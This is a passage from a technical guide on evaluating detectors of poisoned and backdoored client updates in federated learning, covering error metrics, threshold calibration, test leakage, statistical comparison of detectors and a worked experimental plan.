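Precision, accuracy and F1 describe a detector at one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random scores give an area of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The curve doesn't depend on the share of malicious cases, so it is useful for studying whether a score contains any information about attacks.

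Most of the area under the ROC curve lies at false positive rates that no operator would accept. For example, a hypothetical Detector 1 gives 60 per cent of malicious updates a higher score than any benign update and scores the rest at random. A hypothetical Detector 2 gives all malicious updates scores spread evenly through the top 10 per cent of benign scores.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
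| Area under the ROC curve | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 60% | 1% |
| Precision at that FPR, 20% malicious | 99% | 71% |
| Precision at that FPR, 0.1% malicious | 38% | 1% |

Detector 2 has the larger area, but Detector 1 is far more useful in Federation B.

A precision-recall curve shows this difference by plotting precision against the TPR. In Federation B, Detector 2's precision never rises above 1 per cent, while Detector 1's stays at 100 per cent until it has caught 60 per cent of malicious updates. The curve's baseline, which is the precision of flagging updates at random, equals the malicious share, so the curve applies only to federations with the same share. A tester who ran the experiment with 20 per cent malicious updates can use the precision formula to redraw the curve for 0.1 per cent.

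The TPR at a fixed low FPR is the best single metric when the operator knows how many false flags are tolerable. In Federation B, an FPR of 0.1 per cent means one false flag every 20 rounds. In Federation A, one false flag among 80 benign clients gives an FPR of 1.25 per cent, so the tester has to pool several runs to measure an FPR of 1 per cent.

All three methods need suspicion scores. A detector that outputs only flags gives a single point on each curve, although many such detectors compute internal scores that the tester can save. Pooling scores from different rounds can make a detector look worse than it is. If all scores fall as training proceeds, a malicious update in round 900 may score below a benign one in round 10, even if the detector ranks updates perfectly within every round.

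### Detection rates by training stage

A TPR for the whole run doesn't show when the misses occurred. A detector that misses every malicious update in the first 100 of 1,000 rounds and none afterwards has a TPR of 90 per cent. So does one that misses every tenth malicious update throughout. In the first case, 900 rounds of honest training may undo the damage, but in the second, the missed updates keep reinforcing a backdoor until the end.

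*Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (Pham, Dayaratne and colleagues, 2025) found that detection can change a great deal during training. The clients are radio devices that learn to recognise which channels are free to transmit on. Malicious devices falsify the labels of some or all channels. The server holds 200 correctly labelled examples. In each round, the paper's detector, SSVAX, simulates an attack on these examples to produce a sample malicious update. It then clusters the devices' updates and discards those in the same cluster as the sample.

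SSVAX caught every malicious update when attackers falsified all 16 channels. When they falsified only a few, it missed many. These are its false negative rates, measured mainly late in training:

| Channels attacked | 10% of devices malicious | 30% malicious | 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 of 16 | 24% | 14% | 2% |
| 2 of 16 | 45% | 77% | 89% |
| 1 of 16 | 43% | 99% | 99% |

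With one channel under attack, SSVAX failed in the early rounds, improved as the model approached convergence, and then weakened again. Pham and colleagues attribute the early failure to variation among honest updates, which was still so large that one falsified channel made little difference. Once the model had converged, all updates became alike and the attack was again hard to detect. FLTrust also missed many malicious updates early and late in training.

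A variant of SSVAX compared the devices' models by their accuracy on each channel instead of by their parameters. It still let malicious updates through early on, but with two channels under attack, it caught all of them after about round 50 of 100. If it had caught none before then, its TPR for the whole run would have been about 50 per cent, which describes neither half of the training. The simulated attacks were also of the same type as the real ones, which a server couldn't assume.

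A tester should report the TPR and FPR separately for early, middle and late training. It is better to define these stages by the accuracy of a clean run than by round number, because FedAvg needs far fewer rounds than FedSGD. For example, the early stage could last until accuracy reaches 50 per cent of its final value, and the middle stage until it reaches 90 per cent.

### Time to detection and the harm before it

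For detectors that classify clients, time to detection is the number of rounds from a client's first malicious update to its removal. An average over only the detected clients can be misleading. If a detector removes two of Federation A's 20 attackers in round 3 and never finds the others, its average is three rounds. A detector that removes all 20 by round 40 is much better, although its average is worse. Reporting the share of all attackers removed by rounds 10, 100 and 1,000 avoids this problem.

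In Federation B, it makes more sense to count how many updates a malicious phone sends before detection. Only about 9 per cent of phones take part more than once in 1,000 rounds, so a detector that needs two updates from a client can catch at most about nine of the 100 malicious phones.

Even a short delay can matter. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, propose FedMAST, a detector that combines several measurements of each update with records from earlier rounds. Their main CIFAR-10 tests gave it records from a 50-round run without attackers. In another run, they withheld the records and started a scaled backdoor attack in round 1. FedMAST accepted the malicious updates in its two warm-up rounds and rejected all 98 that followed, for a TPR of 98 per cent. In those two rounds, the attack success rate was about 20 per cent. (Some of this may have been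 chance, because a barely trained model assigns some images to the attacker's class anyway.)

How to measure the harm done before detection depends on how people use the model. A keyboard app may use each new version immediately, so the tester should add up the harm over all rounds before detection. If the operator releases only the final model, the tester should measure the harm that remains at the end. FLDetector restarts training after it removes the attackers, so late detection wastes training rounds rather than leaving the model poisoned.

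### How false alarms accumulate

If a detector has a probability $f$ of flagging a benign client in each round, and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one flag in $R$ rounds is

$$1 - (1-f)^R$$

With $f$ at 1 per cent, this chance is 63 per cent after 100 rounds and almost 100 per cent after 1,000. A server that removed clients after one flag would therefore remove nearly every honest organisation in Federation A. Keeping the chance to 5 per cent over 100 rounds would require an FPR of about 0.05 per cent. An honest phone in Federation B takes part in only 0.5 rounds on average, so its chance of being flagged over the whole run is about 0.5 per cent.

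In practice the rounds are not independent, because a client with unusual data tends to look odd in every round. Detectors that use data from past rounds add to the dependence. For example, FLDetector averages its score over ten rounds, so one unusual update affects ten decisions.

Subramanian and colleagues measured how concentrated the false flags were. Across six experiments, FedMAST's FPR was 13.5 per cent, but for five clients it was 69 per cent. These clients accounted for 6.5 per cent of the benign updates and a third of the false flags. Selecting the five worst-affected clients after seeing the results exaggerates the difference, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a rate five times the average. In one of the experiments, the researchers checked the mix of classes held by the five most affected clients and found it similar to that of the other clients. The cause may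 have been something else in their data, or FedMAST's memory of earlier rounds.

The evaluation of PoCQ also suggests that false rejections are not independent. PoCQ suspends a client only after at least three rejections. At its average FPR of 1.1 per cent, the chance of three independent rejections in a row would be about one in a million, but PoCQ suspended 4 of 80 honest clients.

Suppose that a detector has an average FPR of 1 per cent in Federation A and raises 80 false flags in 100 rounds. The number of affected organisations depends on how those flags are distributed:

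| | At least one flag | At least five flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flags fall independently on all 80 honest organisations | 51 organisations | 0.3 organisations |
| All 80 flags fall on one organisation | 1 organisation | 1 organisation |

The independence formula thus overstates how many clients are ever flagged. It also makes rules that wait for several flags look safer than they are. Waiting for five flags protects almost every client in the first row, but a client with an FPR of 69 per cent would reach five flags in about seven rounds.

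Simulations can contain the same mistake. Bouchiha and Blanc estimated clients' reputations by flagging clients at random in each round, at a defence's overall TPR and FPR, so every honest client had the same chance of being flagged. With an FPR of 26 per cent, honest clients' reputations ended at about 0.8, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. In the same simulation, a client with an FPR of 69 per cent would have ended at about 0.5.

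A detector can also falsely flag many clients in the same round. *DROP* (2025) points out that random selection sometimes picks more malicious clients than benign ones. A detector that treats the smaller cluster as malicious then flags the honest clients together. Malicious clients would outnumber benign ones in about 4 per cent of rounds in the setting that Pham and colleagues used to examine existing defences, where 30 of 100 devices are malicious and 10 are drawn each round. *DROP* uses a penalty score that builds up over rounds, so that a few bad rounds don't permanently exclude an honest client. Clients can't build up credit for good behaviour, so an attacker can't behave well at first to offset later penalties.

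The tester should count how many honest clients the detector flags at least once and how many the server's rule would remove. The tester should take both counts from the simulated runs, because the overall FPR doesn't determine either.

### Why a high TPR may not protect the model

Protecting the model depends on what the server accepts. If the malicious share before filtering is $\pi$, the share among accepted updates is

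$$\pi' = \frac{\pi(1-\text{TPR})}{\pi(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR})}$$

Filtering lowers the malicious share of updates only if the TPR is higher than the FPR. Even then, the remaining share may be large enough for the attack to work. In one test on CIFAR-10, Subramanian and colleagues ran FLAME against a split backdoor, with four attackers among the ten clients in each round. FLAME rejected 84 per cent of malicious updates and 18 per cent of benign ones, so about 11 per cent of the updates it accepted were malicious. The attack success rate averaged 90 per cent over the last 100 rounds.

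There is no fixed safe level of accepted malicious updates, though. Under a different backdoor, FedMAST accepted 8 per cent of them, but the attack success rate averaged only 1.6 per cent. The first figure covers all 200 rounds, while the second covers only the last 100. FedMAST's check for that attack starts working only after a client has taken part five times, so most of the misses may have come early.

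False flags can harm the model more than the attack does. Abed and colleagues compared PoCQ with two other detectors for federations without a server, VBFL and LBFL. The table gives averages over five attacks with uneven data. The malicious shares are calculated from the average TPR and FPR:

| Detector | TPR | FPR | Malicious share of accepted updates | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20% | 74.4% |
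| PoCQ | 39% | 1% | 13% | 76.7% |
| VBFL | 29% | 8% | 16% | 76.0% |
| LBFL | 58% | 77% | 31% | 71.0% |

LBFL had the highest TPR but produced the worst model. It rejected honest updates more often than malicious ones, which raised the attackers' share of the accepted updates. Without an attack, it rejected 81 per cent of honest updates and its model reached 71.0 per cent accuracy, the same as under attack. This suggests that the lost training data did more harm than the attackers. Abed and colleagues had already loosened the thresholds of VBFL and LBFL because the published settings stopped the model from learning on uneven data.

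### When a low TPR does little harm

A detector can also miss every attacker while the model stays almost as accurate. PoCQ caught no malicious updates under ALIE, but the model's accuracy was 76.7 per cent, against 77.6 per cent in a clean run. Accuracy under ALIE with no detector was 77.0 per cent, so the attack was nearly harmless at the strength used.

In a test with random noise, PoCQ caught 2 per cent of malicious updates at the weakest noise level and all of them at the strongest. Abed and colleagues argue that noise too weak to detect is also too weak to matter. That is plausible, but the accuracies they report are weak evidence for it. The model's accuracy was about 74.6 per cent at the two weakest noise levels, 3 points below the clean run, and rose to 76.3 per cent when the noise was stronger and still mostly undetected. More undetected noise shouldn't improve a model, so accuracy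 may vary by 2 points or so between runs. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether the missed updates lowered accuracy by 3 points or not at all.

### Detection errors in the FedRecover experiment

Khan and colleagues used FedRecover, the repair method from their re-test of FLDetector, to measure how detection errors affect a later repair. FedRecover needs a record of every client's past updates. The server restarts training without the flagged clients and requests new updates from the remaining clients during a few warm-up rounds. After that, it mostly estimates their updates from the stored ones, using the same L-BFGS technique as FLDetector. It requests real updates at regular intervals and at the end to correct the estimates.

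The federation had 300 FEMNIST writers, 60 of them malicious:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained without an attack | 82% |
| Trained under attack | 66% |
| Repaired, apparently with no detection errors | 74% |
| Repaired, FPR and FNR both 30% | 67% |
| Same errors, 20 warm-up rounds instead of 10 | 70% |

With both error rates at 30 per cent, the repair improved the attacked model by only one point. The server would have kept 18 attackers and removed 72 honest writers, so attackers would still have made up about 10 per cent of those remaining.

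By these figures, detection errors account for 7 of the 15 points lost. But elsewhere in the paper, Khan and colleagues put FedRecover's shortfall on FEMNIST at 11 points rather than 8, in which case the errors would account for only 4. The experiment also can't separate the effects of missed attackers and lost honest clients, because both rates changed together. Two more runs, each with a different one of the rates at 30 per cent and the other at zero, would separate them.

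When both rates were 50 per cent, every client's accuracy was below that of the attacked model before repair. At these rates the detector does no better than tossing a coin for each client, and the attackers' share stays at 20 per cent.

The choice of repair method also matters, because an operator with a good detector might do better to retrain from scratch than to use FedRecover. With real updates in 20 per cent of rounds, FedRecover reached about 76 per cent, while training from scratch with only benign clients for the same number of real rounds reached about 80 per cent.

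### Accuracy for each class and client

Overall accuracy on the main task can hide damage to small classes. Khan and colleagues removed 90 per cent of CIFAR-10's images from every class except one, and trained with trimmed mean as the aggregation rule:

| | Overall accuracy | Average of the ten classes' accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data, no attack | 71% | 71% |
| Balanced data, under attack | 43% | 43% |
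| Unbalanced data, no attack | 68% | 52% |
| Unbalanced data, under attack | 48% | 27% |

The model trained on unbalanced data did well only on the large class, where it classified 64 per cent of images correctly. Its overall accuracy still made it appear to withstand the attack better than the model trained on balanced data.

The same applies to clients. On FEMNIST, the attack reduced overall accuracy from 82 to 66 per cent, and accuracy for most individual writers fell below 66 per cent. False flags can cause similar harm without any attack. If a detector excludes the only hospital with cases of a rare disease, overall accuracy may hardly change while accuracy on that disease falls sharply. In the FedMAST experiment where the detector rejected 83 per cent of the updates from five honest clients, overall accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. The paper doesn't report how well the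 final model worked for those five.

The tester should report accuracy overall, for the worst class, and for the tenth of clients where it is lowest. The clients measured should include those that the detector removed.

For backdoors, the attack success rate needs a precise definition. Subramanian and colleagues exclude test images that already belong to the attacker's target class, because classifying those correctly would count as a successful attack. On a dataset with ten equal classes, including them would give a perfect model an attack success rate of 10 per cent. This might explain why Bouchiha and Blanc report rates between 9.5 and 9.8 per cent for both defences in one of their Fashion-MNIST tests, with any non-zero number of attackers. If so, small differences between those rates don't show which defence works better.

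### Computing time and storage

A detector also has to finish within the time available for a round. Bouchiha and Blanc timed several defences as the number of clients grew:

| Defence | 20 clients | 200 clients |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 0.06 s | 0.35 s |
| Multi-Krum | 0.23 s | 8.6 s |
| AutoDFL | 17 s | 97 s |

Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, so the computation it needs grows faster than the number of clients. AutoDFL is slow because it tests every client's model on validation data.

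The time a detector takes matters only relative to the rest of the round. PoCQ took 125 milliseconds per client to check updates, LBFL 253 and VBFL 1,530. Local training took about 3.6 seconds, so PoCQ's whole protocol, including its digital signatures, added 8 per cent to a round and VBFL's added 45 per cent. FedMAST lengthened training by 9 per cent, or 2.7 seconds per round. The server can also do some of the work while it waits for the clients, as Pham and colleagues suggest for SSVAX's simulated attacks.

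Storage can be a tighter limit. Khan and colleagues needed about 200 gigabytes to keep every client's updates from 1,000 rounds on MNIST. For a model with 1.66 million parameters at four bytes each, keeping all updates from Federation A's 1,000 rounds would take about 660 gigabytes, while keeping only the last ten rounds would take under 7. Keeping a single update for each of Federation B's 100,000 phones would also take about 660 gigabytes. Some methods also make more work for the clients. With FedLAW, for example, the server contacts them twice in each training round.

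### A minimum set of metrics

For each attack, and for clean runs where the metric applies, a report should contain at least the following:

| Metric | Federation A | Federation B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, FPR and precision, with the counts behind them | For clients, after applying the removal rule | For updates, with a separate FPR for rounds without attackers |
| TPR at a fixed low FPR | At 1%, pooled over runs | At 0.1% |
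| Rates by training stage | Early, middle and late | Early, middle and late |
| Time to detection | Share of attackers removed by rounds 10, 100 and 1,000 | Malicious updates accepted before a phone's first flag |
| Accumulated false alarms | Honest organisations flagged at least once, and those removed | Honest phones flagged at least once, and those banned |
| Accuracy on the main task | Overall, worst class and worst-served tenth of clients | The same |
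| Attack success rate, for backdoors | With the detector on and off, and in a clean run | The same |
| Cost | Seconds per round and storage | The same |

Detection accuracy and F1 can be left out, because readers can calculate both from the counts. The area under the ROC curve is optional and is most useful to someone who wants to improve the suspicion score itself.

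## Setting thresholds, repeating runs and comparing detectors

A detector's TPR and FPR depend on its threshold. The tester should set the threshold on clean runs and not change it afterwards. If the tester instead picks the threshold that best separates malicious from honest clients in the attacked runs, the reported TPR and FPR are for a threshold that an operator couldn't have picked without knowing which clients were malicious.

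### Calibrating on clean runs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the federation several times without attackers. The detector computes suspicion scores but excludes nobody.
2. Record each client's score. If the server would remove a client the first time its score passed the threshold, record the client's highest score in any round.
3. Choose an acceptable FPR and set the threshold so that about this share of the recorded scores lies above it.
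4. Fix the threshold, then test with new random seeds, new partitions of the data and attacks that played no part in tuning.

Suppose the tester has $n$ recorded scores and puts the threshold at the $k$th highest. If a new honest client resembles the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. It passes the threshold if it lands in the top $k$, so the expected FPR is

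$$\text{FPR} = \frac{k}{n+1}$$

Fifteen clean runs of Federation A give 1,500 client scores, and setting the threshold at the 15th highest gives an expected FPR of 1 per cent. Each score is a client's highest in the whole run, so the FPR is the share of honest organisations that the server would ever remove. The calibration therefore already allows for false alarms that accumulate over 1,000 rounds.

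The actual FPR can still differ from the calibrated one. A threshold calibrated on clients with similar data will usually flag too many honest clients when their data differs more. Once the detector starts excluding clients, it also changes the training and therefore later scores. Because FLDetector normalises its distances, an attack lowers the honest clients' scores, so the FPR under attack may fall below the calibrated one. The tester should measure the FPR again with the detector switched on, in both clean and attacked runs.

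A real operator may have no data that is certain to be clean. If attackers make up 1 per cent of the calibration clients and have the highest scores, a threshold set for a 1 per cent FPR rises to the level of the attackers' scores. Repeating the calibration with one or two hidden attackers shows how far the threshold moves.

Some detectors replace calibration with an assumption about how scores are distributed. The one in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) measures how far each client's model lies from the previous shared model, fits a normal distribution to these distances, and removes clients more than $\lambda$ standard deviations above the mean. The paper bounds the chance of removing an honest client by

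$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda}\, e^{-\lambda^2/2}$$

which is 0.15 per cent at $\lambda = 3$. This holds only if honest clients' distances follow a normal distribution. Without that assumption, the chance of exceeding the mean by three standard deviations can be as high as 10 per cent, and a few clients with very unusual data are enough to make a distribution far from normal.

Attackers also distort the fit if the server includes their distances in it. If attackers make up a share $p$ of the clients, their average distance can't be more than $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean for all clients. For 20 attackers among 100 clients, that limit is 2. A cut-off at three standard deviations therefore misses every attacker if their distances are equal, however extreme their updates are.

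### SafeFL's median rule

A cut-off can also contain an assumption about the number of attackers. SafeFL-ML's cut-off is the median loss, so the rule, taken literally, flags about half the clients in every round, even when none is malicious. It may flag fewer when several clients tie at the median, because clients exactly at the median keep their weight. Dou and colleagues write that the rule treats half the clients as suspicious, and they offer the clustering variant, SafeFL-CL, as the remedy.

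Their published results don't fit this description. If the detector flags exactly half the clients, its accuracy can't exceed a limit that depends on the malicious share. The table compares this limit with the accuracies reported for SafeFL-ML on CIFAR-10 under the Trim attack, which targets trimmed mean:

| Malicious share | Highest possible accuracy if half are flagged | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
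| 0% | 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 60% | 94% |
| 20% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% | 80% | 90% |
| 40% | 90% | 97% |

The reported FPR doesn't fit the rule either. With 30 of 100 clients malicious, the rule implies an FPR of at least 29 per cent (20 of 70), but the reported figure is 3 per cent. Even if the table has the FPR and FNR swapped, as its accuracy figures suggest, the FPR would be only 13 per cent. SafeFL uses a different rule for the first 25 of the 1,500 rounds, but those are too few to explain the gap.

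The rule as published flags about half of honest clients in a clean round, so someone reimplementing SafeFL-ML from the paper should expect an FPR near 50 per cent in clean runs. The tested program may not have flagged as many, because the experiments may have used a different cut-off or counted flags in another way.

The loss on synthetic data may still be a good suspicion score. A tester can keep the score, replace the median with a threshold calibrated on clean runs, and report results for both versions.

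### How information leaks into a test

A test leaks information when the detector receives something it wouldn't have in real use. The most common leak is probably the true number of attackers. In the BackFed benchmark, Dao and colleagues told Multi-Krum how many updates were malicious in each round, and then named it the best-performing detector. A detector that flags exactly as many updates as there are malicious ones always has equal precision and TPR, because for each benign update it flags, it misses a malicious one. Multi-Krum's precision and TPR are indeed identical for all five backdoors, for example 83.0 per cent each for the fixed trigger. Trimmed mean also needs the number of attackers to decide how many values to discard.

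Knowing the attack can help even more. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, re-examined defences for federated intrusion detection, in which clients train a model to recognise hostile network traffic. Their own defence, RepGuard, compares clients' models with one that the server trains on clean reference data. With two attackers among ten clients, the backdoor succeeded 49 per cent of the time, but only 12 per cent when RepGuard could test each model with the attacker's exact trigger. They argue that earlier near-zero backdoor success rates against this family of defences depended on the same knowledge.

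Tusar and Sazid also list data leaks. Earlier pipelines, including one of their own, had scaled the input features using the whole dataset, so the test examples influenced training. The server's reference data had come from the same pool as the clients' data. They fixed both problems, but their "leakage-free" protocol still gives the server an upper bound on the number of attackers. RepGuard uses this bound to decide how many clients to keep. With a bound of two, it keeps six of the ten clients, so it discards at least two honest ones in every round.

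Client numbers can also leak information, as in the earlier example where the attackers made up exactly two groups of the group partition. Dou and colleagues made the first 30 per cent of clients malicious and used the group partition for most of their datasets, but they don't say how they numbered the clients.

Tuning on the test attack is harder to spot in a published paper. A tester who tries 20 settings against MinMax and reports the best result has tuned the detector on the test attack. On three of their datasets, Khan and colleagues split each client's data into separate parts for training, tuning and testing, which keeps tuning from inflating the accuracy figures. Detection rates could still be inflated if the same attack were used for both tuning and testing. Preventing this requires separate seeds and attacks as well as separate examples.

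A leak can favour the attacker instead. Dao and colleagues report that the experiments for Neurotoxin, one of the durable backdoors, used the same data to train the poisoned model and to measure the attack's success, which tends to overstate the success rate.

The tester should remove each leak where possible. If a method needs the number of attackers as an input, the tester can supply a fixed guess, such as 10 per cent of clients, and keep it while the true share changes. Results with the leak are still useful as an upper limit on performance, provided the report labels them.

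### The run as the unit of uncertainty

Suppose a detector flags none of the 80 honest clients in a run of Federation A. Its true FPR may still be above zero. If clients were independent and each had a probability $p$ of a false flag, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^{80}$. This falls to 5 per cent at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/80} \approx 3.7\%$$

If a detector flags none of 80 honest clients, its false positive rate (FPR) could still be as high as about 3.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the FPR is below 1 per cent at the same confidence level, the tester would need 299 independent honest clients with none flagged.

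Clients in the same run are not independent, however, because they share one partition of the data, one starting model and one training history. Updates are even more closely related, because the same clients send them round after round. One run of Federation A contains 80,000 honest updates. If they were treated as independent, an FPR of 1 per cent would have a margin of error of 0.07 percentage points, but that margin does not account for the different unusual clients that another partition could have produced.

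The remedy is to repeat the whole simulation and treat each run as one observation. Suppose that in ten clean runs of 100 clients each, the detector flags ten clients in one run and none in the other nine. The overall false positive rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent. Treating the clients as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent.

To get an interval that accounts for variation between runs, the tester uses a method called the bootstrap. The tester draws ten runs at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and calculates the FPR of the new set. The tester repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. In the example, a random set may contain the bad run several times or not at all, and the interval is 0 to 3 per cent.

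The bootstrap is unreliable with very few runs, and it fails when no run contains a false alarm, because every resampled set then gives an FPR of zero. The tester can instead apply the earlier formula to runs. If none of 30 clean runs contains a false alarm, up to 9.5 per cent of clean runs could contain one.

Results from only a few runs can be misleading, as Tusar and Sazid found. With three seeds, RepGuard appeared to cut the backdoor's success rate to 36 per cent on very uneven data, but with six the rate was 48 per cent. On another dataset, RepGuard appeared to have a large and statistically significant advantage over FLTrust with three seeds, which disappeared with six. Most detection rates quoted in earlier sections come without any interval, so small differences between them may well be due to chance.

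### Comparing detectors on the same seeds

Some partitions are harder than others for every detector. If two detectors run on different seeds, this variation can hide a real difference between them. Running both on the same seeds, with the same partition, malicious clients and starting model, removes most of it. These invented figures are the percentages of malicious updates that two detectors caught at the same calibrated FPR:

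| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 92 | 71 | 85 | 60 | 88 | 79 | 79.2 |
| Detector Y | 88 | 65 | 82 | 55 | 83 | 76 | 74.8 |
| Difference | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.3 |

If the tester ignores the pairing, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the detectors is 4.3 plus or minus 16 points, which is too wide to show which is better. Using the six paired differences narrows it to 4.3 plus or minus 1.3 points. The tester should use separate random-number generators for the data partition, the choice of attackers and the training. Otherwise, a detector that uses one extra random number can change every random choice that follows.

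The number of seeds also limits what a significance test can show. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the detectors were equally good, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The Wilcoxon test uses only the signs and ranking of the paired differences, so its smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^n$ for $n$ seeds, or 0.063 for five seeds, 0.031 for six and 0.002 for ten. With five seeds, the test can't give a p-value below 0.05 even if one detector does better on every seed.

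On their most uneven data, Tusar and Sazid measured attack success rates of 48 per cent with RepGuard and 86 per cent with FLTrust. A paired t-test, which assumes roughly normal differences, gave a p-value of 0.008, but the Wilcoxon test gave 0.06. With six seeds, the Wilcoxon test gives 0.06 if RepGuard did worse on just one seed and that seed had the smallest difference of the six. RepGuard is probably better in that setting, but six runs leave the size of its advantage very uncertain.

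Many comparisons produce false discoveries. If a tester compares two equally good detectors in 30 independent settings and accepts p-values below 0.05, the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79 per cent. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

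Holm's correction is strict. Tusar and Sazid found that RepGuard beat FLTrust on two measures of classification quality, with p-values of 0.040 and 0.032. Neither result would be significant after correcting for just these two comparisons, because the smaller p-value is above 0.05/2. The measures are closely related, so the correction is stricter here than it needs to be. With 30 comparisons and ten seeds, no Wilcoxon test can pass, because the smallest p-value it can give is 0.002, which is above 0.05/30. It is better to name one main comparison before testing, such as the average difference in TPR over all settings, and present the rest as exploratory.

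### Baselines and equal tuning

Comparing a detector with three simple baselines shows how much it contributes. With no defence, the server averages all updates, which shows how much harm there is to prevent. Random flagging excludes as many clients as the detector does but picks them at random. Its expected TPR equals its FPR, so a detector that flags half the clients needs a TPR well above 50 per cent to show that it does better than chance. Perfect removal excludes exactly the attackers, which shows the best result detection alone could achieve.

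The remaining baseline is a limit on update length, which the tester can set at, say, the median length in clean runs. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that it protected models from untargeted attacks in cross-device federations about as well as more sophisticated rules. In their clean CIFAR-10 runs with 1,000 clients, accuracy was 86.6 per cent both with the limit and with plain averaging, compared with 46.9 per cent for Krum.

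BackFed's CIFAR-10 results show why these baselines belong beside every detector. The table gives the success rates of two backdoors, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack:

| Defence | Fixed trigger | A3FL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 96.9% |
| Length limit | 48.9% | 90.0% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 99.6% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSight | 68.2% | 96.9% |
| FLDetector | 51.9% | 93.5% |
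| RFLBAT (another detector) | 39.0% | 93.8% |
| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 12.2% | 60.5% |

With the fixed trigger, three of the six detectors did worse than no defence, and four did worse than the length limit. FLAME's precision and TPR imply that, in rounds with attackers, it excluded almost half the honest updates but only 12 per cent of the malicious ones. Malicious updates would then have made up about 23 per cent of the updates it accepted, compared with about 15 per cent before filtering. The benchmark gives no confidence intervals, so the gap between FLDetector and the length limit may be due to chance.

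For an untargeted attack, the tester can express a defence's accuracy as the share of avoidable harm that it prevented:

$$\frac{A_{\text{defence}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

The result is 0 if the defence does no better than having no defence, and 1 if it matches perfect removal. It becomes unstable when the attack does little harm, because the denominator is then close to zero.

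Evaluations should report the model's accuracy alongside the backdoor success rate. On one of Tusar and Sazid's datasets, the backdoor succeeded 33 per cent of the time without a defence and almost always with a defence. They attribute the lower rate to the undefended model being a poor classifier, not to resistance to the attack.

A comparison is also unfair if the tester tunes one detector carefully and runs its rivals with default settings. Tusar and Sazid rebuilt P4P, a rival defence, from its published description because its code wasn't public. Their version classified traffic no better than an undefended model, although P4P's designers had reported gains in accuracy. Tusar and Sazid blamed missing details about its settings and rightly didn't claim to have beaten it. Published settings can fail too. Khan and colleagues had to raise a published learning rate tenfold to reproduce an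 earlier paper's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST.

Every detector in a comparison should get the same number of trial configurations, on the same tuning runs, and a threshold calibrated to the same false positive rate. The tester should first try to reproduce at least one published result for each competing detector. If that fails, the tester should report the failure and leave that detector out of the ranking.

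### A full plan for Federation A

The following plan tests a detector that removes clients. The server runs FedAvg for 1,000 rounds, and all 100 organisations take part in every round.

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Data heterogeneity | Dirichlet with $\alpha$ = 10, 0.5 and 0.1 per class, equal amounts of data | 3 |
| Attack | Sign flipping, label flipping, scaled backdoor, MinMax, and one adaptive attack | 5 |
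| Malicious clients | 5 and 20 of 100 | 2 |
| Random seeds | 1 to 10 | 10 |

This makes $3 \times 5 \times 2 \times 10 = 300$ attacked runs. There are also 30 clean runs, one for each combination of heterogeneity level and seed. The 20 per cent share allows comparison with many published results. The 5 per cent share addresses Chen and colleagues' objection that unrealistically high participation by malicious clients can misrepresent how effective an attack is.

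The tester first tries 20 configurations of each detector on seeds 11 to 15, with random noise and ALIE as the attacks. The tester also searches for the adaptive attack on these seeds, then fixes all settings except the threshold.

The clean runs can both set and check thresholds, as long as no run checks a threshold it helped set. The 15 clean runs with seeds 1 to 5 set the threshold for every run with seeds 6 to 10, and vice versa. Each threshold uses 1,500 client scores, pooled over the three heterogeneity levels because a real server wouldn't know $\alpha$. The tester should still report the FPR for each level, since a pooled FPR of 1 per cent may include zero at $\alpha = 10$ and 3 per cent at $\alpha = 0.1$.

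The baselines and a rival detector use the same seeds:

| Method | Attacked runs | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Detector under test | 300 | 30 |
| Rival detector | 300 | 30 |
| No defence | 300 | 30 |
| Length limit | 300 | 30 |
| Perfect removal | 60 | 0 |

Perfect removal needs only 60 runs because the attack makes no difference once the attackers are removed. Random flagging needs no runs to establish its error rates. The total is 1,380 runs, each with up to 100,000 local trainings. If one local training takes a hundredth of a second, a run takes up to about 17 minutes and the whole plan up to about 16 days on one machine.

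BackFed and FLPoison, the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, offer ready-made attacks and defences, and BackFed's parallel training was more than seven times as fast as FLPoison with 100 clients per round. If computing is still short, the tester can make these cuts, in this order:

1. Save the updates from the runs without a defence and let every detector score them. This gives detection rates without further training, but doesn't show how exclusions would change the model or later updates. Full runs are then necessary only for the settings where damage matters most.
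2. Stop varying everything at once. Run all five attacks at $\alpha = 0.5$ with 20 attackers (50 runs). Then change only the heterogeneity, to 10 and to 0.1, or only the number of attackers, to 5, and use just the two attacks that were hardest to detect during tuning (60 runs). This reduces 300 attacked runs to 110, but can't show whether very uneven data is especially harmful when attackers are few.
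3. Shorten the runs if clean accuracy stops improving well before round 1,000.
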